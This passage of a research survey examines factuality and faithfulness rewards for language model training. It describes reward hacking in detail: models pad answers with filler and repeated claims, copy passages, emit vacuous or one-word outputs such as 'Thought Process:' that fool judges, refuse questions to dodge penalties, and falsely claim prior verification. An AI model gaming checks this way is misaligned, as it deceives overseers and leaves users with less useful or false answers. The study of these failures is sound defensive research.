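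When Chen and colleagues trained with the precision term alone, the answers did not become brief. They contained many more supported claims than after supervised training, probably in part because $F/(T+1)$ favors longer answers. But GPT-4o preferred them only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term improved both precision and detail, yet GPT-4o's preference fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues read these answers and found that general, less relevant statements had inflated both scores. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

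The preference term largely corrected this when $\lambda$ was 0 or 0.01, but not when it was 0.1. At 0.1, the model wrote 88% more supported claims than before training, and GPT-4o again preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not.

The evaluation used the original VeriScore with different extraction and verification models from those in training, so the gains don't depend on the quirks of one model. They could still depend on quirks of the method, and Chen and colleagues had no human raters. In one of their published examples, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained model dropped a false founding date and an invented riot, but it gave the correct founding year and the street address twice each. In its reasoning, it wrote of the address, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before", although it had no search tool. The reward applies only to the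 answer, so it doesn't penalize such statements in the reasoning.

### Irrelevant claims in later tests

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the results with about a tenth of the training steps, updating only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original, and the number of supported claims fell. The reward barely increased, so this run is weak evidence of what full training would do.

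Answers with more supported but irrelevant claims tended to get a higher reward. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, a model trained without the preference term wrote that it had no information on him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The reward's first term gave this answer 0.93. An honest one-line reply could not have scored close to that, even with the preference term, which adds at most 0.1.

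About 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the full reward contained such filler. But the figure was between 36% and 46% for every method Amatya and colleagues tested that produced long answers, so their short training run doesn't show that the reward increased the filler.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that a VeriScore reward can lower the quality of answers. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward cut the rate of false claims from 61.9% to 40.6% on two benchmarks of long answers. But the model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests. The trained model wrote more irrelevant facts and trivially true statements.

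They proposed a reward of 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. This reduced false claims to 37.5% and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9. Under this rule, filler can't make up for an error, but short answers are much more likely to pass. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims passes 35% of the time and one with 25 claims passes 7% of the time. With a weak KL penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, but tripling the penalty prevented this. On biographies, training reduced the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

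### A checklist of facts the model already knows

Counting supported claims rewards every true statement equally. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards an answer for covering particular facts. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, keeps those supported by Wikipedia, and removes duplicates and unimportant items. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this left a checklist of about 11 facts per question.

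During training, a judge marks each fact on the list as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The recall reward is the share of all listed facts that are consistent. The precision reward is the share of consistent facts among those that aren't missing. An answer that gets six of ten facts right, contradicts one and omits three has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.86. The answer is the premise and each listed fact is a hypothesis, the reverse of VeriScore, so omitting a fact lowers recall.

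The checklist can't detect false claims about anything else. A separate truthfulness model therefore rates every claim in the answer, and the average rating is the third reward. This model was trained on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted, but it rates claims without being given evidence. On a balanced test, it was right 83% of the time. Because training requires no searches, scoring an answer took 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore on the same hardware.

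The table shows how the weights affected the 14-billion-parameter model. Precision and recall come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Here recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. For the preferences, GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with the base model's on LongFact, one of the benchmarks that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Preferred on LongFact |
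|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness, equal weight | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but nearly halved recall. The combined reward raised precision by 12 points without lowering recall. The preference rates above 90% are less impressive because the comparison was with a base model that had no training as an assistant.

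A more demanding comparison started from a model that had already learned to answer questions. Rewarding it only for precision lowered its LongWiki recall from 50% to 47%. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall to 62%, and the full checklist method reached 66%, with precision 3 points higher. Most of the recall gain therefore came from rewarding detail, and choosing which facts to reward added less.

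Filler doesn't raise the checklist score, but it can still raise the average truthfulness score if it is more likely to be true than the rest of the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues limit this with a length penalty and a small reward for general quality.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma* (May 2025), Li and Ng proposed a step-wise reward that doesn't depend directly on the number of claims. They split the model's reasoning into sentences and gave each one +1 if the supplied evidence entailed it, −1 if the evidence contradicted it and 0 if it did neither. They averaged these scores and added the result to the reward for a correct answer. Unlike the FaithRL method of Nie and colleagues, this doesn't penalize a remark such as "Wait", and training can still encourage a supported sentence in a response that ends in a wrong answer. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 48% to 83% on a test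 that asks which of two answers is true. That test measures how well a model recognizes false statements, not how many it would write in a long answer.

### Errors that counting claims can miss

VeriScore can check only the claims that its first step extracts. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same answers, it produced the same list of claims less than half the time. It also counted near-duplicates separately, such as two almost identical statements that a woman was a community leader. If an answer with 9 of 10 claims supported repeats one true claim three more times in slightly different words, the count becomes 12 of 13 and the first term of the reward rises from 0.82 to 0.86.

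The evidence is another source of error, because a true claim counts as false if the search fails to confirm it. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web results with the subject's Wikipedia article, the precision of long biographies fell by about 20 points. Two of them also labeled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted but only 65% of its rejections. Wrong rejections steer a model away from facts that are hard to find online. The labelers also relied on retrieved evidence, so they could not have caught false claims that are widely repeated.

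Removing the penalty for missing evidence doesn't solve this. Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that the documents didn't contradict, and it again learned to write true but less relevant statements.

Omissions are harder to detect because the claim count gives every supported claim the same weight. An answer about the Harwick bridge could list 20 true facts about its trams and leave out that the bridge is now closed, and the claim count would not penalize it. The preference term might, but only if the 8-billion-parameter judge detects the omission, and the judge's own reference answer may also omit the closure. A checklist would penalize the omission only if one of the base model's eight answers had included the closure and the claim was supported by Wikipedia.

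## Long answers rewarded for supported sentences learn to copy

A model that answers from passages can satisfy an entailment judge by repeating one of them. The small reasoning models that Nie and colleagues trained similarly restated their context. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write long answers, rewarding them for the share of sentences that the passages supported, and the models learned to copy. Penalties meant to prevent copying led to refusals and empty statements, so Pham and colleagues designed a reward that gives copied sentences no credit.

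### What copying adds to the reward

The checker is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of MiniCheck. It counts a sentence as supported if it assigns a probability of support of at least 0.5, and the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that pass. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. All other sentences count as the model's own.

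Suppose a share $\rho$ of an answer's sentences is copied and the remaining $1-\rho$ are the model's own. The checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the model's own. The reward is the average of these two rates, weighted by how many sentences of each kind the answer contains:

$$R = (1-\rho)\, s_a + \rho\, s_c = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than the model's own, the reward rises linearly with the copied share $\rho$. With $s_a$ = 0.80 and $s_c$ = 0.95, raising $\rho$ from 0.4 to 0.8 lifts the reward from 0.86 to 0.92. In a ten-sentence answer, this means the model has replaced four of its own sentences with copied ones, and the sentences it still writes are no more reliable than before.

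Pham and colleagues measured this gap in four open models before any training. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Across all the models and question sets they sampled, it rejected the models' own sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones.

The checker is mostly right to treat copied sentences as more faithful to their source. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the errors, 12.2% of the models' own sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. But the model didn't write the copied sentences, so they give no evidence that it can report a passage accurately in its own words.

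Pham and colleagues sorted the models' own sentences by similarity to the closest sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar third, so the preference doesn't depend on the cutoff for counting a sentence as copied.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) had raised the same concern about summarizers, which can become more faithful simply by copying more. They compared then-recent methods for improving faithfulness with a control that copied to the same degree, and the methods were not consistently more faithful than the control.

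Copying can also make answers less useful. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found a correlation of −0.96 between how often an engine's citations supported its statements and how useful people found its answers. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness, partly because it copied sentences that didn't address the question. The correlation rests on few data points because it compares whole search engines, but the copied answers illustrate how it can arise.

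### From 74 words to 14

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, with eight answers per question. The prompt told the model to answer "in your own words". The table shows results on separate ASQA questions. It includes the share of the model's own supported sentences that are empty, meaning the checker would accept them with only the question as the premise. For a question about a song, "The song was released" is empty. Exact match is the share of the reference's short answers that appear in the response.

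| Training | Reward | Exact match | Length in words | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
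| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

GRPO without any penalty brought the reward close to its maximum. After training, 81% of the answers contained only copied sentences, up from 15%. Exact match fell, showing that the answers had lost much of the requested information.

Copying alone can't account for a reward of 98.9, because an answer copied from beginning to end would have averaged about 96 if the checker had kept accepting copied sentences at the original rate. Shortening an answer can also raise the reward, which is the share of its sentences that are supported. An answer with two supported sentences out of three scores 0.67, and deleting the unsupported one raises this to 1. An answer with one sentence, if it is supported, scores as much as an answer with ten supported sentences. By contrast, the precision term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues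 used for answers from memory gave a higher score to the longer of two equally accurate answers.

Llama-3.1-8B reached an even higher reward of 99.8 with hardly any copying. Its answers shrank to fewer than eight words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. The reward therefore favors any text that the checker is unlikely to reject, and copying is only one way to produce such text.

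### Penalties that led to refusals

The KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at its original level, but the model's refusals more than doubled, its answers became shorter, and more of its sentences were empty. The penalty probably did little to discourage refusals because the model already refused 6% of the questions. Pham and colleagues trained with only one penalty weight, 0.04, and argue from the formula for the optimal policy that a larger weight would shrink the reward's gain along with the shortcuts.

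The copy penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the copied share of the answer's words. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the gap $s_c - s_a$ measured on the training questions, 0.071 for this model, so that a copied sentence would get no more reward than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model now declined 64.5% of the questions, usually by saying that the passages did not contain the answer.

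A refusal avoids the penalty because it copies nothing. It also usually passes the checker, since the average reward could not have reached 92.0 if the checker had rejected most refusals. Across four models and five question sets, training with the copy penalty led to 3,821 refusals, and 47% of them were wrong because the passages answered the question at least in part. Before training, the same four models gave 575 refusals, of which about 15% were wrong.

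Even DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, increased copying. Pham and colleagues then used only pairs of answers whose copied shares differed by at most two percentage points, and copying still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. The checker tends to score sentences higher when they stay close to the passages, so the preferred answer may contain more near-copies even when it has no more exact copies.

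Other rewards have made models say less. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave an answer a reward of 1 if every sentence was supported and 0 otherwise. This raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 41% for Qwen3-4B, but the answers covered fewer of the key points each question called for (33% instead of 46%). In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, answers shortened sharply within a few training steps. Also rewarding coverage of the key points raised coverage to 50%, with 27% of answers fully supported.

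A reward can also explicitly favor refusal. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore earns more on average unless the model has at least a two-thirds chance of being right. Training collapsed into refusals in every run that used the published learning rate or skipped the preparatory supervised stage.

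### Credit for the model's own sentences

Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), the remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, changes both the reward and the comparison inside GRPO. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copy test:** less than half of the sentence consists of runs copied from the passages.
- **Vacuity test:** the checker does not accept the sentence from the question alone.
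- **Support test:** the checker accepts the sentence from the passages.

The credit for a sentence that passes all three depends on the checker's probability $p$:

$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}$$

This gives 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9, and 1 at certainty, so a sentence that barely passes gets almost no reward.

ASC then compares each sentence with all the other sentences in the group's answers. Under ordinary GRPO, a copied or empty sentence benefits from appearing in an answer that scores well. Pham and colleagues measured this effect in the untrained models' answers. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the empty ones, and 75.5% of those that pass all three ASC tests. GRPO penalizes most unsupported sentences, but it barely separates copied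 sentences from supported ones that the model wrote itself.

Suppose the question is "When did the Harwick bridge open, and which vehicles used it?" and the newsletter is the only passage. The model writes two answers, and the checker assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the two supported sentences that the model wrote in its own words.

| Sentence | Answer | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, ASC |
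|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Harwick bridge opened in June 1931." | A | Copied | 0 | +1 | −0.82 |
| "Vehicles used the bridge." | A | Empty | 0 | +1 | −0.82 |
| "Trams ran across it for about 27 years." | A | Passes | 0.85 | +1 | +1.22 |
| "Tram service over the bridge ended in 1958." | B | Passes | 0.85 | −1 | +1.22 |
| "It has a steel frame." | B | Unsupported | 0 | −1 | −0.82 |

The passage supports all of answer A and half of answer B, so GRPO raises the probability of everything in A and lowers the probability of everything in B. ASC raises the probability of only the two sentences that pass the tests, one from each answer. In general, a sentence that fails a test gets the lowest advantage in its group, which is negative whenever any other sentence earns credit.

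The example also shows a drawback of ASC. It discourages the copied sentence as strongly as the invented steel frame, even though only the copied sentence directly answers the first half of the question. The model can recover the lost credit by stating the date in different words, but none of the three tests requires it to.

### Results in twenty settings

Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Llama models and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which played no part in training. They compared ASC with GRPO plus the KL penalty, the copy penalty, and a "sentence reward" that scores sentences individually but lacks the copy test, the vacuity test and the graded credit. All the methods used the same KL penalty.

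The table gives averages over the five sets for one model from each family. Gemma-4-31B, a held-out judge from a different model family, measured the error rate, which is the share of the model's own sentences that the passages don't support. A smaller MiniCheck model, also not used in training, counted the supported ones.

| Model and training | Error rate | Supported own sentences per answer | Words copied | Length in words | Refusals |
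|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 4.9% |
| With KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 23.3% |
| With copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 92 | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 50 | 4.7% |
| With KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 49 | 4.0% |
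| With copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.41 | 15.5% | 40 | 7.0% |
| Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 50 | 4.0% |
| ASC | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 55 | 0.7% |

In all 20 settings, ASC lowered the error rate, by a median of 38%, and increased the number of supported sentences that the model wrote itself, by a median of 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals fell in every setting. The number of unsupported sentences per answer also fell in 16 settings and did not rise significantly in any, so the lower error rate doesn't come only from adding safe sentences.

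ASC's advantage in error rate is less clear. The sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. Pham and colleagues exclude a result from their ranking if copying, empty sentences or refusals rose by more than three percentage points, or if the answers shrank below 85% of their original length. Under this rule, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 settings. With a limit of ten points instead of three, it has the lowest in only eight, mainly because the sentence reward then stays in the ranking. The more reliable difference is in how much supported text the model writes itself.

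The most independent evidence comes from human annotators. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, Pham and colleagues took one random sentence that Llama-3.1-8B had written itself before ASC training and one from after it. Annotators who didn't know which was which found 33.2% of the earlier sentences and 24.8% of the later ones unsupported (p = 0.01). This confirms the improvement but suggests that it is smaller than the judge, Gemma, measured. The human count fell by 25% in relative terms, while Gemma's count for the same model on ELI5 fell by 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. Gemma's count was also lenient, because Pham and colleagues treated a sentence as an error only when Gemma rejected it with near certainty.

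Whole answers improved less than individual sentences. Two language models compared ASC's answers with the untrained models' and preferred ASC's 51.0% and 49.1% of the time. ASC did better against the other training methods, particularly the copy penalty, which lost about two thirds of the comparisons. In 75 pairs, human annotators preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, and the rest were ties. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. ASC also had a lower average on the original training reward than the sentence-reward and KL-penalty models, so the models with the highest reward did not give the best answers.

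### What each part contributes

Pham and colleagues removed parts of ASC one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copy test, the share of copied words rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, above the untrained model's 28.1%. Scoring sentences individually is therefore not enough to prevent copying. The error rate was about the same or lower on four of the five question sets, but the model wrote fewer supported sentences of its own.

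Without the vacuity test, the share of empty sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%. On ExpertQA, whose questions were written by specialists, the error rate roughly doubled, from 3.7% to 7.5%. The error rate fell slightly on two other sets, where the untrained model had written fewer empty sentences.

Restoring GRPO's comparison of whole answers made the model write more but raised its error rate on four of the five sets. Replacing the graded credit with pass or fail raised the error rate on all five, by between 0.3 and 0.7 points. This last effect is small compared with the variation between training runs. Two ASC runs that differed only in their random seeds had error rates of 4.5% and 3.4% on ASQA.

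### Paraphrases, mistakes and missing refusals

The copy test detects only runs of five or more identical words, so a close paraphrase can count as the model's own sentence. "The Harwick bridge opened in June 1931" is copied entirely from the newsletter. Adding "was" before "opened" splits the match into runs of three and four words, so the copied share drops from 100% to zero.

Pham and colleagues found no sign that training had exploited this. Near-copies became less common in 17 of the 20 settings, and fewer sentences fell just below the copying threshold. But the sentences that counted as the model's own were no further from the passages than before. In one published example, the ASC model reworded a passage's description of Linux from "very much like UNIX" to "very similar to UNIX". A reader gains little from that change, but it can help turn an uncredited sentence into a credited one.

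ASC also inherits the mistakes of its checker, whose balanced accuracy on RAGTruth's human labels was only 0.75. None of the tests measures relevance either. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the ASC model gave the correct rate, then added an unrequested sentence about annuities and payment schedules. The factuality rewards in the previous section encouraged the same kind of addition.

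A more serious problem is that refusals nearly disappear. A refusal usually fails the vacuity test or the support test and so earns nothing, even when the passages don't contain the answer. ASC answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. On those questions, 5.5% of its sentences were unsupported, and the judge generally preferred the refusal, with ASC winning 32.3% of 181 comparisons. A statement can be faithful to the passages without answering the question, and a user may prefer to hear that the answer is missing. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals.

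### Training a model to copy on purpose

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat copying as the remedy in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, presented at ICLR 2026. They started from the same RAGTruth data and noticed that models that copied more also made fewer unsupported statements. Their system, CopyPasteLLM, learns to build answers from fragments of its source.

DeepSeek-V3 created the training data by answering 365 questions in six ways, three ordinary and three that relied heavily on copying. In the strictest copying method, the model selected relevant sentences from the source and only changed their order. In another, it added short transitions, and in the last, it revised a draft repeatedly until enough of it came from the source. Long and colleagues filtered the results for support, copying, relevance to the question and fluency. They then trained smaller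 models with DPO to prefer the best copied answer.

The main test was FaithEval, a benchmark whose sources have been altered to support a false answer. A model succeeds by giving that answer. After training, Llama-3.1-8B did so 92.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative method. Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% and Mistral-7B 89.3%. Average accuracy with unaltered sources also rose, from 90.3% to 95.7%.

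These comparisons somewhat favor CopyPasteLLM, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though not from the part used for testing. Copying was also only one cause of the improvement. Where a correct answer was available, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to some of the rejected ones. Without these additions, accuracy on another benchmark often fell nearly to the untrained model's level. Removing the copied responses from the training data also lowered accuracy.

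CopyPasteLLM did not collapse into single copied sentences. Its median response had 126 tokens, and 84% of it came from the source, compared with 55% for ordinary answers. One likely reason is that the filters required relevance and fluency as well as support. Another is that DPO used a fixed set of responses, so the model could not be rewarded for generating shorter and shorter answers. The models that Pham and colleagues trained with DPO also copied more, but their answers kept most of their length.

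The method works best when a passage states the answer outright. Long and colleagues tested this with PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.8% to 84.6% on questions where the expert labelers had agreed at once, but accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% where they had first disagreed. Long and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of fragments that settle the question.

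### When to copy

The two studies agree that copied text is more faithful to its source, but they train models for different uses. Copying makes sense when exact wording matters, as with a drug dose or a contract clause, and when the source is reliable and contains the answer. It also makes an answer easy to check. If a lawyer asks what a contract says about late payment, a paraphrase adds a risk of error for little benefit. Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary support reward is adequate where users want quotations.

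ASC suits questions whose answers require combining or explaining several passages. No sentence in the newsletter states that trams crossed the Harwick bridge for about 27 years, so a model that only copies can't give that answer. On ELI5 and ExpertQA, the untrained models copied least and made the most errors. A reward that models can satisfy by quoting does little to train them to combine and explain passages, which is what users need.

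Neither approach protects against a false source. CopyPasteLLM's high score on FaithEval means it repeats false statements when its source contains them, a risk Long and colleagues warn about. An ASC model would also earn credit for giving the newsletter's misprinted date in its own words.

What a model copies also matters. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined copying in the reasoning that models write before they answer. The test problems were long arithmetic problems in which most of the text was irrelevant and the position of every necessary fact was known. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55% to 64% of them correctly when less than 40% of its reasoning was copied. With more copying, accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero, while the reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. But correct responses copied more of the necessary facts and less of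 the irrelevant text than incorrect ones did.

Fang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for overlap with the necessary facts and a penalty for overlap with the rest:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{acc}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{Overlap}(y, \text{key evidence}) - \beta\,\mathrm{Overlap}(y, \text{other text})$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $y$ is the written reasoning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the bonus and the penalty. Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, this reward raised average scores by up to 4.6 points on five benchmarks and reduced copying. It requires training data in which the relevant passages are marked. An entailment judge can't identify those passages, because a copied sentence is supported whether or not it helps to answer the question.

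## Judges that accept empty answers, and which errors a model finds

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge rewarded answers that contained no information. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For each question, the judge compared the policy's response with a reference answer and decided whether they matched. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, despite a small KL penalty. Given 5,000 new questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases, and its other responses were similar opening phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

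### Accurate judges that accept empty answers

To see how common this was, Zhao and colleagues gave 12 judges ten responses that could not be correct. Some were a single space or punctuation mark, and others were phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The standard prompt included an instruction to reject incomplete solutions. The table shows how often seven of the judges accepted these responses across five sets of questions. The last column gives the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary model answers labeled by humans.

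| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty ones more than four times as often. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate but accepted empty answers much less often than Qwen2.5-72B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Removing the question from the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 88% to zero on grade-school arithmetic,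 but only from 62% to 50% on open-ended reasoning questions.

Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge, Master-RM-7B, to fix the problem. They started with 160,000 labeled judgments and added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence, all labeled incorrect. These first sentences usually restate the task, and none matched any of the ten test responses. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture produced a judge that agreed with human labels as well as GPT-4o did. Ordinary training data accounts for most of the improvement, since a judge fine-tuned on the 160,000 judgments alone accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses. Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM on fixed inputs and did not train a policy against it.

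*Checking the Checkers* did test a similar repair in training. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on a set of math problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on phrases it had wrongly accepted prevented every such collapse on two datasets. A new search still found other phrases that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### What carries over to entailment judges

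A judge that compares answers with a reference is plainly wrong to accept "Thought process:". An entailment judge is less clearly wrong, because a text without claims contains nothing that the source fails to support. Accepting such a text may be a reasonable judgment of support and still be a bad reward. The Llama model that Pham and colleagues trained benefited from this when it learned to write "A song was released."

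Some entailment judges also score empty text higher than real summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace replaced summaries with the unfinished sentence "the document discusses", and average scores from SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose by more than 0.2. In one example they selected, adding the phrase to a claim about water raised MiniCheck's score from 0.005 to 0.49, just short of the cutoff that Pham and colleagues used. Scores from GPT-4o mini, the only prompted model in the test, barely changed.

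*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in judges that check math answers. Huang and colleagues tested 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answers. These often fooled judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict, but almost never fooled xVerify, a fine-tuned model that outputs only the verdict. When they trained a policy with xVerify, the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts on the same outputs. MiniCheck also gives no reasoning, so the lack of reasoning does not by itself explain xVerify's resistance.

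None of these three teams trained a policy against an entailment judge, so it is unknown whether a summarizer would learn to write "the document discusses" on its own, or whether training on truncated answers would protect an entailment judge as it protected Master-RM. GRPO should reinforce outputs the same way with an entailment judge, because reinforcement depends on how often the policy writes an output and how often that output is rewarded, whatever question the judge is answering.

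### Why average accuracy is not enough

A judge's errors can be random or systematic. Random errors don't favor any kind of output, so the policy has no particular behavior to learn from them. *Checking the Checkers* reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in one experiment, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% accuracy on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

A systematic error depends on some property of the output, which the policy can learn to produce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly. They altered the checker so that it also accepted any output containing a chosen word. According to *Checking the Checkers*, training with the unaltered checker led to 85.6% correct answers, compared with 64.3% when the checker accepted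 "Certainly" and 0.6% when it accepted "python".

The difference came from what the model wrote along with each word. It still did the arithmetic after "Certainly", but to include "python" it wrote code that nothing executed and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the word would get from a perfect checker. If the word is common at the start and its conditional advantage is negative, training usually collapses. If the conditional advantage is positive, performance tends to stop improving early. Rare words with a negative conditional advantage usually disappear before doing harm.

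In the same experiments, a checker with a lower error rate sometimes produced a worse model. One altered checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Another accepted errors in only one direction. It made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a less accurate model, apparently because the model learned to err consistently in that direction. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. It rejected almost all correct answers at first, but this only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese.

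A judge's overall accuracy still matters. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But two judges with at least 92% accuracy can wrongly accept different outputs, and a benchmark average doesn't show whether the policy ever writes those outputs.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two facts in one number. For each pattern, they measure how often the starting policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it as correct. The product gives the number of rewards the pattern can expect per training step, which they call its exposure:

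$$E = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Suppose 2% of responses are a lone bracket and the judge accepts it 63% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the policy writes about five such responses and about 3.2 of them earn a reward, so the exposure is 3.2. With the same number of responses per step, a phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes once in a thousand responses has an exposure of 0.23.

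Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns, nearly all from Huang and colleagues. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced any of the patterns naturally, so they planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers. They made three versions of the policy, rotating each pattern's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4%. Because the same judge scored the same patterns at different frequencies, they could separate the effect of frequency from that of the false-positive rate.

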